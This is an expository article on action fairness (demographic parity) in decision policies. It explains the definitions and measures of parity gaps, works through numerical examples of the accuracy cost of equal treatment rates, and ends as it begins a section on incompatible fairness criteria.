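# Action fairness: equal treatment rates across groups and their cost in accuracy

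## What action fairness requires of a decision policy

Action fairness requires a rule for making decisions about people to assign each action, such as granting a loan, offering a training place or ordering an inspection, at the same rate in every group defined by a sensitive attribute like sex or race. If a lender approves 45% of its male applicants, it must also approve 45% of its female applicants. Computer scientists have studied the same condition for predictions since about 2009, mostly under the names demographic parity and statistical parity. The newer name comes from policy learning, a field between statistics and economics that uses past records to work out which action each person should receive.

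Formal rules already guide many such decisions. US judges consult risk scores when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. COMPAS, a tool that produces such scores, labelled Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as high risk substantially more often than white defendants, although race was not among its inputs (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*). *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) studies how an algorithm might assign unemployed people in Switzerland to courses. In both settings, a rule can serve its stated goal well and still treat groups at very different rates.

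### Decisions, predictions and rates

A policy is a rule that maps what the decision maker knows about a person to an action, or to a probability of an action. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write it as a function d(x), the probability that a person with visible attributes x gets the action. The treatment rate of a group is the share of its members to whom the policy assigns the action. The action can be detention as well as a scholarship, so a high treatment rate may be good or bad for the group. The base rate is the share of a group with the outcome that the decision maker is trying to predict, such as repaying a loan.

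A decision policy needs a threshold or some other rule for turning a prediction about a person into an action. In the model of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a judge who cares only about safety and the costs of detention detains everyone whose estimated risk reaches c, the cost of detention in units of crime prevented. Two judges with the same risk scores and different values of c will detain different shares of each group. Bearth and colleagues point out that a standard classifier is trained to reproduce historical patterns, whereas policy learning is used to find the assignment of actions with the best results. The best assignment depends on the treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes to a person's expected outcome, but no record shows the same person both with and without the action.

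In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants for a programme. Strong applicants succeed with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.3.

| Group | Strong | Weak | Expected successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 0.60 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 24 + 21 = 45 | 0.45 |

Suppose that the policy uses a cut-off of 0.5, so every strong applicant gets a place and nobody else does. The treatment rates are then 60% in A and 30% in B. The parity gap, the difference between the two rates, is 30 percentage points. This is twice the difference in base rates, because strong and weak applicants differ by only 0.5 in their predictions (0.8 and 0.3) but by 1 in their chance of getting a place. With the same predictions, the gap would be zero at a cut-off of 0.2, where everyone gets a place, or at 0.9, where nobody does. Whether a policy meets the requirement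 therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the predictions.

### The condition

Action fairness holds if, for every action a and every pair of groups g and g′,

P(action = a | group = g) = P(action = a | group = g′).

Action fairness requires the action to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, so an observer who learns which action a person received should learn nothing about the person's group. The strong-only policy does not meet this requirement. It gives 60 of its 90 places to members of A, so guessing that a successful applicant belongs to A would be right two times in three. Under action fairness, the guess would be right half the time, because A makes up half of the applicants.

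The requirement that rates be equal for every action matters when there are more than two actions. Bearth and colleagues imagine an employment office with two programmes, vocational training and computer courses, where women gain more from vocational training and men more from computer courses. A policy that only maximises employment assigns all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses. The rate of receiving some programme is 100% for both sexes, but the policy violates action fairness as much as possible because the rate for each programme is 100% for one sex and 0% for the other.

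The condition does not fix the common rate, which may be 5% or 95%. It also does not determine who within a group gets the action, so the programme could take 45 people from each group by merit, by lot, or by deliberately picking the weakest members of B. The formula does not include outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions*, a 2020 survey, writes the rate for classifiers as true positives plus false positives, divided by the number of people in the group. Correct and mistaken approvals therefore count alike, and the condition does not depend on base rates. An auditor can check it from a list of groups and actions before anyone knows who succeeded.

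A policy can treat groups at equal rates on each of two attributes but at unequal rates on their combinations. In a population of 50 Swiss women, 50 Swiss men, 50 foreign women and 50 foreign men, a policy that treats only the Swiss women and the foreign men treats half of the women, half of the men, half of the Swiss and half of the foreigners. Bearth and colleagues avoid this problem in their Swiss application by comparing the four combined groups directly.

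### From demographic parity to action fairness

The idea entered machine learning as a constraint on classifiers. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) considered training data with undesirable dependencies, which a classifier trained directly on the data reproduces in its predictions. They tested two ways to find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute.

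In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) generalized the condition. Their classifier maps each person to a probability distribution over any finite set of outcomes, such as the credit card offers an advertising network might show. Their definition also allows a tolerance, so parity can hold approximately. They did not recommend parity as a complete account of fairness, and they presented cases in which it holds but individuals still fare badly. They proposed that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, given some agreed measure of similarity.

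The condition has since gained several other names. *Machine learning fairness notions* lists demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as synonyms of statistical parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) still defines it as members of both groups having an equal probability of being assigned to the positive class. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already restated it for actions, defining statistical parity as courts detaining an equal proportion of defendants in each race group.

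The name "action fairness" came later, from Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*. Off-policy learning means learning a new policy from records that an earlier policy produced, and the earlier policy may have discriminated. The goal is a high policy value, the average outcome in the population if everyone follows the policy. For a yes-or-no action they write it as

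V(π) = E[π(X, S) · Y(1) + (1 − π(X, S)) · Y(0)],

where π is the probability of the action for a person with features X and sensitive attribute S, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the person's outcomes with and without the action. Fairness can enter this setting at the action or at its result, and the two names follow from that: action fairness compares what the policy does to each group, and value fairness compares the benefit each group receives.

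### Parity among comparable people

Equal overall rates may look like the wrong demand when groups differ in something that plainly bears on the decision. Conditional parity is the usual alternative. It requires equal treatment rates only among people who share a feature that the decision maker accepts as a legitimate ground. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of prior convictions: among defendants with the same number, courts should detain Black and white defendants at equal rates. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, use credit grades. With L for the legitimate feature, their condition is

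P(action = a | group = g, L = l) = P(action = a | group = g′, L = l)

for every action and every value l. If L is a constant, everyone falls into one stratum and the condition turns back into action fairness.

The strong-only policy satisfies parity conditional on strength. It treats 100% of the strong in both groups and 0% of the weak in both groups, while its overall rates are 60% and 30%. To see how the two fit together, let a policy treat strong applicants with probability p and weak ones with probability q, whatever their group. The rate in A is 0.6p + 0.4q and the rate in B is 0.3p + 0.7q, so the parity gap is

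0.3 × (p − q).

The 0.3 is the difference in the groups' shares of strong applicants, and p − q is the weight the policy puts on strength. The gap disappears only if p equals q, that is, if the policy ignores strength.

A policy can also satisfy action fairness and fail conditional parity. If the programme takes 45 people from each group, strong applicants first, it takes 45 of the 60 strong applicants in A, and all 30 strong applicants and 15 of the 70 weak ones in B. The overall rates match, but a strong applicant has a 75% chance of a place in A and a 100% chance in B, while a weak applicant has no chance in A and about a 21% chance in B.

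What action fairness requires therefore depends largely on which features count as legitimate. Cui and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers and suggest income, savings or credit history for lending. A critic who thinks past discrimination shaped those features will not accept them, and the formula gives no way to settle that dispute.

### Three uses of one name

Not all researchers use "action fairness" to mean equal treatment rates. Frauen and colleagues alone describe it in two ways. Informally, they say that people with different sensitive attributes "but otherwise equal characteristics" should receive the same action. For instance, a woman and a man with the same academic subject should have the same chance of a student loan. Their formal definition requires that the policy not be a function of the sensitive attribute and that its output be statistically independent of that attribute.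 Leaving the attribute out of the policy is enough to satisfy the informal description. Statistical independence is a stronger requirement, and it is why they can call action fairness the equivalent of demographic parity.

The policy in the paper's worked example meets both the prose description of action fairness and the formal one, so the example doesn't show how they differ. Half of the female students and half of the male students have high grades, and the policy gives loans to everyone with high grades. It therefore treats equally qualified women and men alike and lends to exactly 50% of each sex. If the share of students with high grades differed between the sexes, as the share of strong applicants does between groups A and B, the same policy would meet the prose description but not the formal one.

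Bearth and colleagues present their definition as the one from Frauen and colleagues, but they keep only the independence requirement, which allows a policy to use the sensitive attribute. Their final decision rule first splits people by sex and nationality, then applies different thresholds for age and past earnings to each of the four groups to bring their treatment rates together. Taken literally, the formal definition of Frauen and colleagues excludes such a rule.

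Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, go the other way. Their introduction glosses action fairness as "equalized treatment assignments", which a reader could easily take for equal rates. The definition they then work with requires only that the policy give each action the same probability to any two people with the same covariates x, whatever their groups: π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x). Applicants with the same test score, in their example, have the same chance of admission regardless of gender. To satisfy this, the decision maker can simply drop the sensitive attribute from the rule. (They call the condition "action-equal opportunity". Elsewhere in the field "equal opportunity" usually means equal true positive rates, which is something else again.)

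The reason that this allows unequal rates is a matter of averaging. A group's treatment rate is the average of the policy's probabilities over the people in the group:

P(a | s) = Σₓ π(a | x) · P(x | s).

Bian and colleagues' definition makes the first factor the same for both groups but doesn't constrain the second, the distribution of covariates. If that distribution differs between the groups, their averages will generally differ too. In the running example, the average is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6 for group A and 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3 for group B. The definition amounts to conditional parity with every covariate accepted as legitimate, including any that act as proxies for the missing attribute.

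Three policies for groups A and B separate the definitions:

| Policy | Rate in A | Rate in B | Same probability at the same strength (Bian and colleagues) | Independent of group (Bearth and colleagues) | Both (Frauen and colleagues, formal definition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the strong | 60% | 30% | yes | no | no |
| Treat 45 in each group, strong first | 45% | 45% | no | yes | no |
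| Draw lots, 45% chance for everyone | 45% | 45% | yes | yes | yes |

When strength is the only known feature, the strictest definition allows only lotteries that give everyone the same odds. Real data usually allow more options, because some useful features may be unrelated to the group and the policy can rely on those. As the table shows, a policy can be "action fair" in the sense of Bian and colleagues and still have a parity gap of 30 points, so the label is hard to interpret without knowing which definition is being used.

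Bian and colleagues also define a counterfactual version. Suppose an applicant called Nancy has a test score of 59 and would have scored 50 had she been male. The policy is fair in this sense if a woman with 59 and a man with 50 have the same chance of admission. Nobody observes the second score, so the definition needs a causal model of how gender affects test results. Bearth and colleagues avoid causal definitions because they do not want to impose such assumptions, and they accept that their criterion therefore addresses only the observable side of unfairness.

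### Measuring the gap

Few real policies have exactly equal treatment rates, so we need a measure of the gap. The simplest is the difference between two groups' rates, sometimes called the Calders-Verwer score. For the strong-only policy, it is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. With more than two groups, a natural summary is the largest difference between any two.

Another common measure is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, which the four-fifths rule of US employment practice uses with a benchmark of 0.8. The strong-only policy has a ratio of 0.5. Differences and ratios can give opposite impressions when an action is rare. If a policy treats 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. In this example, the refusal rates are 98% and 99%, and their ratio is 0.99.

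When there are several actions, Dwork and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in rates over all actions. Suppose an office sends 50% of women to vocational training and 30% to computer courses, and offers 20% neither. For men, the figures are 30%, 50% and 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. This is also the largest gap between the two groups' rates for any set of actions. With a single yes-or-no action, the distance is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of receiving it.

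Bearth and colleagues report Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categorical variables that runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect association:

V = √( χ² / (N × (C − 1)) ).

N is the number of people, and C is the number of groups or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. χ² compares the observed counts with the counts expected if action and group were independent. In the running example, each group would have 45 treated and 55 untreated people under independence. Each observed count differs from the expected count by 15, so χ² = 2 × 15²/45 + 2 × 15²/55 ≈ 18.2, and V = √(18.2/200) ≈ 0.30.

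V is convenient because it covers many groups and actions with one number, but it does not show which group receives which action, and it can be small even when a rare action is distributed very unequally. For example, if two equally large groups have treatment rates of 2% and 1%, V is only about 0.04. Bearth and colleagues report a V of 0.065 for the actual assignments by Swiss caseworkers. About three quarters of the unemployed people in that sample received no programme, and several programmes each took only one or two percent, so one group could still have been assigned to a particular course at a much higher rate than another.

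A decision maker may also state in advance how large a gap is acceptable. Cui and colleagues call this tolerance ε and require the difference in rates to be at most ε, within each stratum of the legitimate feature if there is one. Setting ε = 0 requires exact parity. With ε = 0.10 and no strata, the programme could take 50 people from A and 40 from B.

### Chance in small groups

If the 200 applicants are the entire population and the programme has already chosen, the rates of 60% and 30% are exact. Usually, though, an auditor has a sample and wants to know how the policy treats people in general, so the observed rates may differ from the true ones by chance. An observed treatment rate r in a group of n people has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). If a policy's true rate is 45% in both groups and the sample has 100 people per group, the observed gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage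 points and will fall within 14 points of zero in 95% of samples. That margin is about 31 points with 20 people per group and 1.4 points with 10,000.

A gap of 30 points is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment in groups of 100 but rather weak evidence in groups of 20. Most of the error comes from the smaller group, so more data on the majority hardly help. Comparing 20 people with 10,000 still leaves a range of about 22 points. Dividing people by sex and also by nationality or age increases the error because the resulting groups are smaller.

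Cramér's V cannot be negative, so chance pushes it above zero even when a policy is perfectly fair. For a yes-or-no action, a fair policy produces an average V of roughly 0.13 with two groups of 20 and about 0.06 with two groups of 100. Someone who compares V across samples of different sizes may therefore mistake an effect of sample size for a difference in fairness.

A group's small size also affects the policy before anyone audits it. Cui and colleagues list scarce data on minorities as one source of unfairness, because estimates of treatment effects for those groups have high variance. The policy then bases its decisions about them on less reliable estimates.

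Large samples have the opposite problem, because tests detect gaps too small to matter. Bearth and colleagues evaluate their policies on 11,860 people. One of the adjusted policies has a V of 0.028 and a p-value of 0.001, which conventionally rejects independence. The same policy has a log Bayes factor of −27. This factor weighs the evidence for independence against the evidence for dependence, and anything below −2 counts as strong support for independence. The two tests measure different things, and with this many people the p-value is a poor guide to whether the gap is large enough to matter. Comparing an interval around the estimated gap with a tolerance the decision maker set beforehand would be more informative than either test.

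## How equal treatment rates reduce accuracy

Some policies that treat groups at equal rates are less accurate than they need to be, such as assigning every place by lottery. The accuracy lost to action fairness is therefore the difference in accuracy between the best policy overall and the best policy with equal rates. A decision maker can easily find both if they know each person's probability of success and have records of the right outcome.

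### The best policy under the constraint

Let b(x) be the net benefit of treating a person with features x rather than leaving them untreated. Suppose that the aim is accuracy, the share of people whose decision matches their outcome. Treating someone who succeeds with probability p is the correct decision with probability p, and not treating them is correct with probability 1 − p. The net benefit is the difference:

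b = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The formula for b depends on the policy's aim. For the judge in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model, b is p − c, the risk minus the cost of detention. For a programme that changes people's outcomes, b is based on the treatment effect. The derivation is the same in each case. Without a constraint, the best policy treats everyone whose b is positive and nobody else.

Now suppose that this policy treats a larger share of group A than of group B. Let w_A and w_B be the groups' shares of the population, r_A and r_B their treatment rates, and d(x) the probability of treatment. The Lagrangian method charges the decision maker an amount λ per unit of parity gap and then maximizes what is left:

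E[d(x) · b(x)] − λ(r_A − r_B).

Treating one more person raises a group's rate by more if the group is small. Each treated member of A therefore incurs a charge of λ/w_A, and each treated member of B earns a credit of λ/w_B. The best policy treats

- a member of A if b > λ/w_A,
- a member of B if b > −λ/w_B.

When the aim is accuracy, these conditions become cut-offs on p of ½ + λ/(2w_A) for A and ½ − λ/(2w_B) for B. The decision maker raises λ from zero until the two groups' treatment rates are equal. As λ rises, the cut-offs move in opposite directions, but their average, weighted by group size, stays at ½.

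No other policy with equal rates can do better. If the rates are equal, the charge is zero, so the policy's value is the same with or without it. The threshold policy has the highest value net of the charge, because it makes the best choice for each person separately. Since its own charge is also zero, its value is at least as high as that of any other policy with equal rates. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, obtain the same cut-offs from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on finding the most powerful statistical test at a given rate of false alarms. (Their corollary on demographic parity drops the 2 from the denominator, but their main theorem has it.)

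The multiplier λ measures how much the parity constraint lowers the policy's value at the margin. If the decision maker tolerates a gap one percentage point wider, the policy's value rises by about λ percentage points. Cui and colleagues allow a gap of up to ε. In their version, λ is zero if the unconstrained policy already meets this limit. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the gap exactly ε.

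Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived group-specific thresholds more directly. Once the common treatment rate is fixed, it is best to treat the people with the highest b in each group, so each group has one cut-off. That leaves only the common rate to choose. They also showed that under conditional parity the cut-off depends on both the group and the legitimate feature. With more than two groups, each group g has its own multiplier λ_g and a cut-off on b of λ_g/w_g, and the multipliers sum to zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these threshold corrections to several sensitive attributes at once.

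### Solving the running example

In the running example, strong applicants succeed with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.3, so b is 0.6 for strong applicants and −0.4 for weak ones. The best unconstrained policy therefore treats only the strong applicants, 60 from A and 30 from B. It makes an expected 72 correct decisions among these 90 people and 77 among the 110 weak applicants, for a total of 149 out of 200, or 74.5%.

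The policy has to close a gap of 30 people. Adding 30 weak members of B reduces expected correct decisions by 0.4 per person, or 12 in total, while withdrawing places from 30 strong members of A reduces them by 0.6 per person, or 18 in total. Any mixture of the two reduces them by between 12 and 18, so the best policy adds the 30 weak members of B. Expected correct decisions then fall to 137, and accuracy to 68.5%.

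The multiplier gives the same answer. B's cut-off reaches the weak applicants when −λ/0.5 equals −0.4, so λ is 0.2 and the cut-offs on p are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Each point of the gap closed lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, so closing the 30-point gap lowers it by 6 points. The weak members of B are exactly at their cut-off, and the policy treats 30 of the 70, chosen for instance by lot. Theorems about thresholds often assume continuous scores to avoid such ties. Zeng and colleagues also cover the discrete case, where the best policy has to randomize in a specific way.

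| Policy | Treated in A | Treated in B | Error in A | Error in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 60 | 30 | 24% | 27% | 74.5% |
| Half the gap | 60 | 45 | 24% | 33% | 71.5% |
| Parity, number of places free | 60 | 60 | 24% | 39% | 68.5% |
| Parity, 90 places | 45 | 45 | 33% | 33% | 67.0% |
| Parity, 60 places | 30 | 30 | 42% | 27% | 65.5% |

When the number of places is not fixed, all of the loss in accuracy occurs in group B, where the error rate rises from 27% to 39%. Group B also receives 30 more places, and nine more of its members can be expected to succeed in the programme. Whether B is worse off overall depends on what a place is worth to someone who is likely to fail. Failing a course may do little harm, but defaulting on a loan can leave the borrower worse off.

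A programme with a fixed budget can't reach parity just by adding people. With 90 places, parity requires 45 in each group, so 15 strong members of A lose their places to 15 weak members of B. Each swap reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which leaves 134, or 67.0%. Expected successes among the people treated fall from 72 to 64.5. The price of parity rises from 0.2 to 0.25 because the policy can no longer rely only on adding people, the adjustment that loses less accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, with continuous scores, fixing the number of people treated is equivalent to choosing a suitable cost per treatment, so the best policy still has one threshold per group.

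With a fixed number of places, equal treatment rates reduce accuracy in both groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes a similar point with an example about diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds 1.5%. Screening everyone above that cut-off covers about 85% of people overall, but the rate differs by race and ethnicity. Doctors could equalize the rates by screening the riskiest 85% of each group, but they would then miss some patients who would benefit in some groups and screen people for whom it isn't worthwhile in others. Screening has no value to a patient apart from its medical benefit, so, unlike with scholarships, a higher rate doesn't compensate anyone.

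### Group sizes and hidden attributes

The most accurate way to reach parity depends on how large the groups are. Suppose that A has 900 members and B has 100, with the same proportions of strong applicants as before. Treating 30 weak members of B still reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 12, but there are now 1,000 decisions, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points. The cut-off for B is again 0.3, while A's rises only from 0.5 to 0.52.

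If the group sizes are reversed, the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to treat fewer people in A. Raising B's rate to 60% would mean treating 270 more weak people and making 108 fewer correct decisions. Lowering A's rate to 30% would mean leaving 30 strong people untreated and making 18 fewer correct decisions, which reduces accuracy by 1.8 points. In this example, raising B's rate loses less accuracy than lowering A's only when A makes up more than 40% of the population. Either change satisfies the equal-rate condition, so a decision maker who wants parity to expand access has to add that as a separate requirement.

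Group size also limits the total loss of accuracy. The decision maker can always close the gap in treatment rates by changing decisions only in the smaller group, and each change loses at most one correct decision. The loss therefore cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the original gap. With a minority of 10% and a gap of 30 points, overall accuracy falls by at most 3 points, though accuracy within the minority could fall by much more.

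All of these policies use the sensitive attribute, because they apply different cut-offs to different groups. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also derived the best rule for a decision maker who cannot see the attribute. For parity, it amounts to treating a person if

b(x) > λ · [P(A | x)/w_A − P(B | x)/w_B].

The cut-off now varies from person to person. It is higher for people whose features suggest they belong to A and lower for people whose features suggest they belong to B.

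Equal treatment rates can reduce accuracy far more when the policy cannot see the group. If strength is the only visible feature in the running example, a policy has equal rates only if it treats strong and weak applicants at the same rate. The most accurate such policy treats everyone, because slightly more than half of the applicants would succeed. Its accuracy is 52.5%, compared with 68.5% when the policy can see the group, and the price of parity rises from 0.2 to about 0.73. The example is extreme, because real data usually include useful features that have little to do with the group. But hiding the group can never lower the price of parity, because it only reduces the set of policies to choose from.

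### How the cost grows as the gap closes

The fairness–accuracy frontier shows the highest accuracy that any policy can reach at each parity gap. In the running example, when the number of places is not fixed, the frontier is a straight line from 74.5% accuracy at a gap of 30 points to 68.5% at a gap of zero. Halving the gap reduces accuracy half as much as closing it, because each additional weak member of B who gets a place lowers the expected number of correct decisions by the same 0.4.

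The loss of accuracy usually grows faster than that. The decision maker starts with people close to the cut-off, for whom the decision hardly affects accuracy, and then has to move on to clearer cases. Suppose the groups are equally large and p is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in A and between 0 and 0.8 in B. A cut-off of 0.5 treats 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B. Equal treatment rates require cut-offs of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which lower accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Halving the gap requires cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.45 and lowers accuracy by only 0.31 points, so closing the second half of the gap reduces accuracy three times as much as closing the first.

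Menon and Williamson proved that the loss in accuracy is convex, meaning that each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Zeng and colleagues proved the same for a broader class of fairness measures. This is a strong reason to state a tolerance instead of demanding exact parity, at least where closing the last few points of the gap matters little morally. Menon and Williamson caution that their result doesn't apply when fairness is measured by the ratio of the two rates, as in the four-fifths rule.

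The frontier for parity depends only on the groups' sizes and on how p is distributed within each group. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç et al., 2026) uses this to estimate the frontier from only a list of probabilities and group labels. The paper shows that values of λ between zero and the larger group's share are enough to trace the whole frontier. The estimate is a useful benchmark because if a learned policy lies well below it, part of the accuracy loss comes from the learning method rather than the parity requirement.

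### A lower bound from base rates

A simple bound holds even for a decision maker who knows nothing about the distribution of p. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact parity

error in A + error in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

A group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its treatment rate. For example, if 60% of a group would succeed and the policy treats 50%, at least 10% of the decisions must be wrong. Under parity, both groups have the same treatment rate, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the policy has a parity gap, the lower bound on the sum of the error rates falls by the size of the gap.

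The base rates in the running example are 0.60 and 0.45, so the bound is 15%. Under the best policy with parity, the error rates are 24% and 39%, which sum to 63%. Under the unconstrained policy, they still sum to 51%. The bound holds but is uninformative here, because most errors come from the difficulty of predicting who will succeed.

The bound becomes informative when prediction is nearly perfect. If the decision maker knew exactly which 60 members of A and 45 members of B would succeed, the unconstrained policy would make no mistakes. Parity would force 15 wrong decisions, lowering accuracy from 100% to 92.5%, and the bound would hold with equality. Better prediction therefore doesn't prevent parity from reducing accuracy when base rates differ. The bound also gives both groups' error rates equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes. As Zhao and Gordon point out, overall error can remain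 small while the error for a minority is large.

### Errors as distances

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives a more exact result by using whole distributions instead of base rates. It expresses the minimum error under parity as a Wasserstein-barycenter problem. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance one has to move people to turn the first into the second. A barycenter is a kind of average, the distribution whose total distance to several given ones, weighted by group size, is smallest.

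A yes-or-no decision can be pictured as a move along a line from 0 to 1. Each person starts at p, the probability that treating them is the right decision, and moves to 1 if treated and to 0 if not. The distance moved equals the chance that the decision is wrong. For someone at 0.8, that chance is 0.2 if treated and 0.8 if not. Without a constraint, the most accurate policy moves everyone to the nearer end. Parity requires the same share of each group to end up at 1, and the problem is to find the share that minimizes the total distance moved.

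In the running example, the best share is 60%. In A, 60 people move 0.2 and 40 move 0.3, for a total of 24 units. In B, 30 strong people move up by 0.2, 30 weak people up by 0.7, and 40 weak people down by 0.3, for a total of 39. Together that is 63 units for 200 people, an error rate of 31.5%, so accuracy is again 68.5%. For a problem this small, the barycenter adds nothing to the threshold solution, but the theorem of Xian and colleagues also covers any number of groups and more than two actions, where a single cut-off per group no longer describes the policy.

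The same geometry applies when the decision is an amount, such as a salary. Parity then requires the whole distribution of amounts to be the same in each group. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) showed that the prediction with the lowest squared error under this condition depends on a person's rank within their own group. The method averages the amounts predicted for people at that rank in every group, weighted by group size.

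Suppose that the median candidate has a predicted market salary of 40,000 in a minority that makes up 20% of candidates, and of 50,000 in the majority. Both candidates then receive 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 48,000. The order within each group stays the same. The increase in squared error has a simple form for two groups:

w_A · w_B · (average squared difference between the groups' amounts at the same rank).

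*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) splits the total loss into the ordinary prediction error, which comes from the limits of the data, and the loss added by requiring parity. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) relaxes exact equality by letting each group keep its own adjusted distribution, as long as the distributions stay within a chosen distance of each other.

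### When parity is free and when it is expensive

Requiring parity loses nothing if the unconstrained policy already treats the groups at equal rates. This is always so when p has the same distribution in each group, and it can also happen when the distributions differ. Cui and colleagues give an example in which the benefit of treatment is either 2 or −2 in one group and either 6 or −2 in the other, with equal chances. The best policy treats half of each group, so it already satisfies parity. Requiring the predicted benefits themselves to have equal distributions would reduce value without improving parity.

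Xian and colleagues note that when groups have equal base rates, parity does not reduce accuracy if outcomes are perfectly predictable, but in general it can. For example, a new group C has 100 members who each succeed with probability 0.45. Groups B and C then have the same base rate of 0.45, yet under a cut-off of 0.5, 30% of B and nobody in C would be treated. Parity lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in this case. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two simulated populations that have equal average risk. The one with more people at the high-risk end has a higher detention rate under any sufficiently high cut-off applied to both.

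When parity reduces accuracy, the total loss is the number of changed decisions multiplied by the average loss on each. The number of changed decisions grows with the parity gap, and the average loss depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. The loss is large in the running example because nobody has a score between 0.3 and 0.8. In the example with evenly spread scores, the original gap is 25 points instead of 30, but the loss is only about a fifth as large. Parity causes little loss when many people have b close to zero, and none when enough people have b exactly equal to zero.

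Menon and Williamson relate the cost to alignment, their term for how far the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. In one of their examples, a single feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A person has the good outcome if the feature is above 0 and belongs to the sensitive group if it is above t. At t = 0, the outcome and the group coincide, and parity rules out any useful prediction. As t rises, they overlap less and the cost falls. The cost is also low when the features barely predict the group. A decision maker may therefore reduce the cost by collecting features that predict the outcome equally well in both groups, although better information can also widen the gap.

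### Frontiers for differences in error

Economists also study a fairness–accuracy frontier that defines fairness differently. In *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a policy is fairer if the groups' error rates are closer together, whatever their treatment rates. One policy dominates another if it has a lower error rate for each group and a smaller difference between the two rates. The frontier consists of the outcomes that no feasible policy dominates.

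On this measure, the strong-only policy in the running example is already close to fair, with error rates of 24% and 27%. The best policy with equal treatment rates has error rates of 24% and 39%, which widens the gap from 3 points to 15. A result about one frontier therefore may not hold for the other.

The shape of their frontier depends on whether the inputs are skewed towards one group. Liang and colleagues call inputs balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best policy, and group-skewed otherwise. Inputs may be skewed when, for example, a hospital keeps more accurate records on richer patients. Liang and colleagues prove that a concern for fairness can justify lowering accuracy for both groups only if the inputs are skewed.

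The running example has skewed inputs if the policy uses only strength. Treating only the strong is best for both groups, and A has the lower error rate. The most accurate way to equalize the error rates is to refuse a sixth of the strong applicants in each group, which raises both rates to 30%. Someone who cares enough about equality could defend that. If the policy can also use group membership, refusing just five strong members of A makes both error rates 27%. As with treatment rates, less accuracy is lost to equality when the policy uses group membership.

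Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else, such as a hospital, chooses the algorithm. If the inputs are balanced, banning group identity as an input makes the regulator worse off, however much weight they put on fairness. If the inputs are skewed, a ban may help, because the hospital would otherwise use group identity only to increase accuracy.

Estimating such frontiers is harder than drawing them for a known population. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) derives limits on how closely a designer can approach the frontier with a finite sample, and finds that sampling error affects the groups' welfare unequally. Outcomes may also be missing for part of the population. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers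 with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem and lets the measure of fairness differ from the measure of accuracy. If the fairness measure is whether each person is treated, the difference between the groups is again the parity gap.

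## Which fairness criteria cannot hold together

In the running example, the most accurate policy with equal treatment rates gives 60 places to each group. In A, 80% of the people it treats succeed, compared with 55% in B. It also treats 30% of the people who would fail in A, compared with 49% in B. Many critics of algorithms regard such differences as unfair in themselves and have defined two further criteria to rule them out, equal predictive value and equal error rates. When base rates differ, no policy can meet any two of the three criteria exactly unless its decisions are unrelated to the outcome or predict it perfectly.

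### Criteria that use the outcome

Equal error rates require the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) in each group:

TPR = P(treated | would succeed), FPR = P(treated | would fail).

Equal predictive value reverses the condition. It requires people with the same decision to succeed equally often in each group:

v₁ = P(would succeed | treated), v₀ = P(would succeed | untreated).

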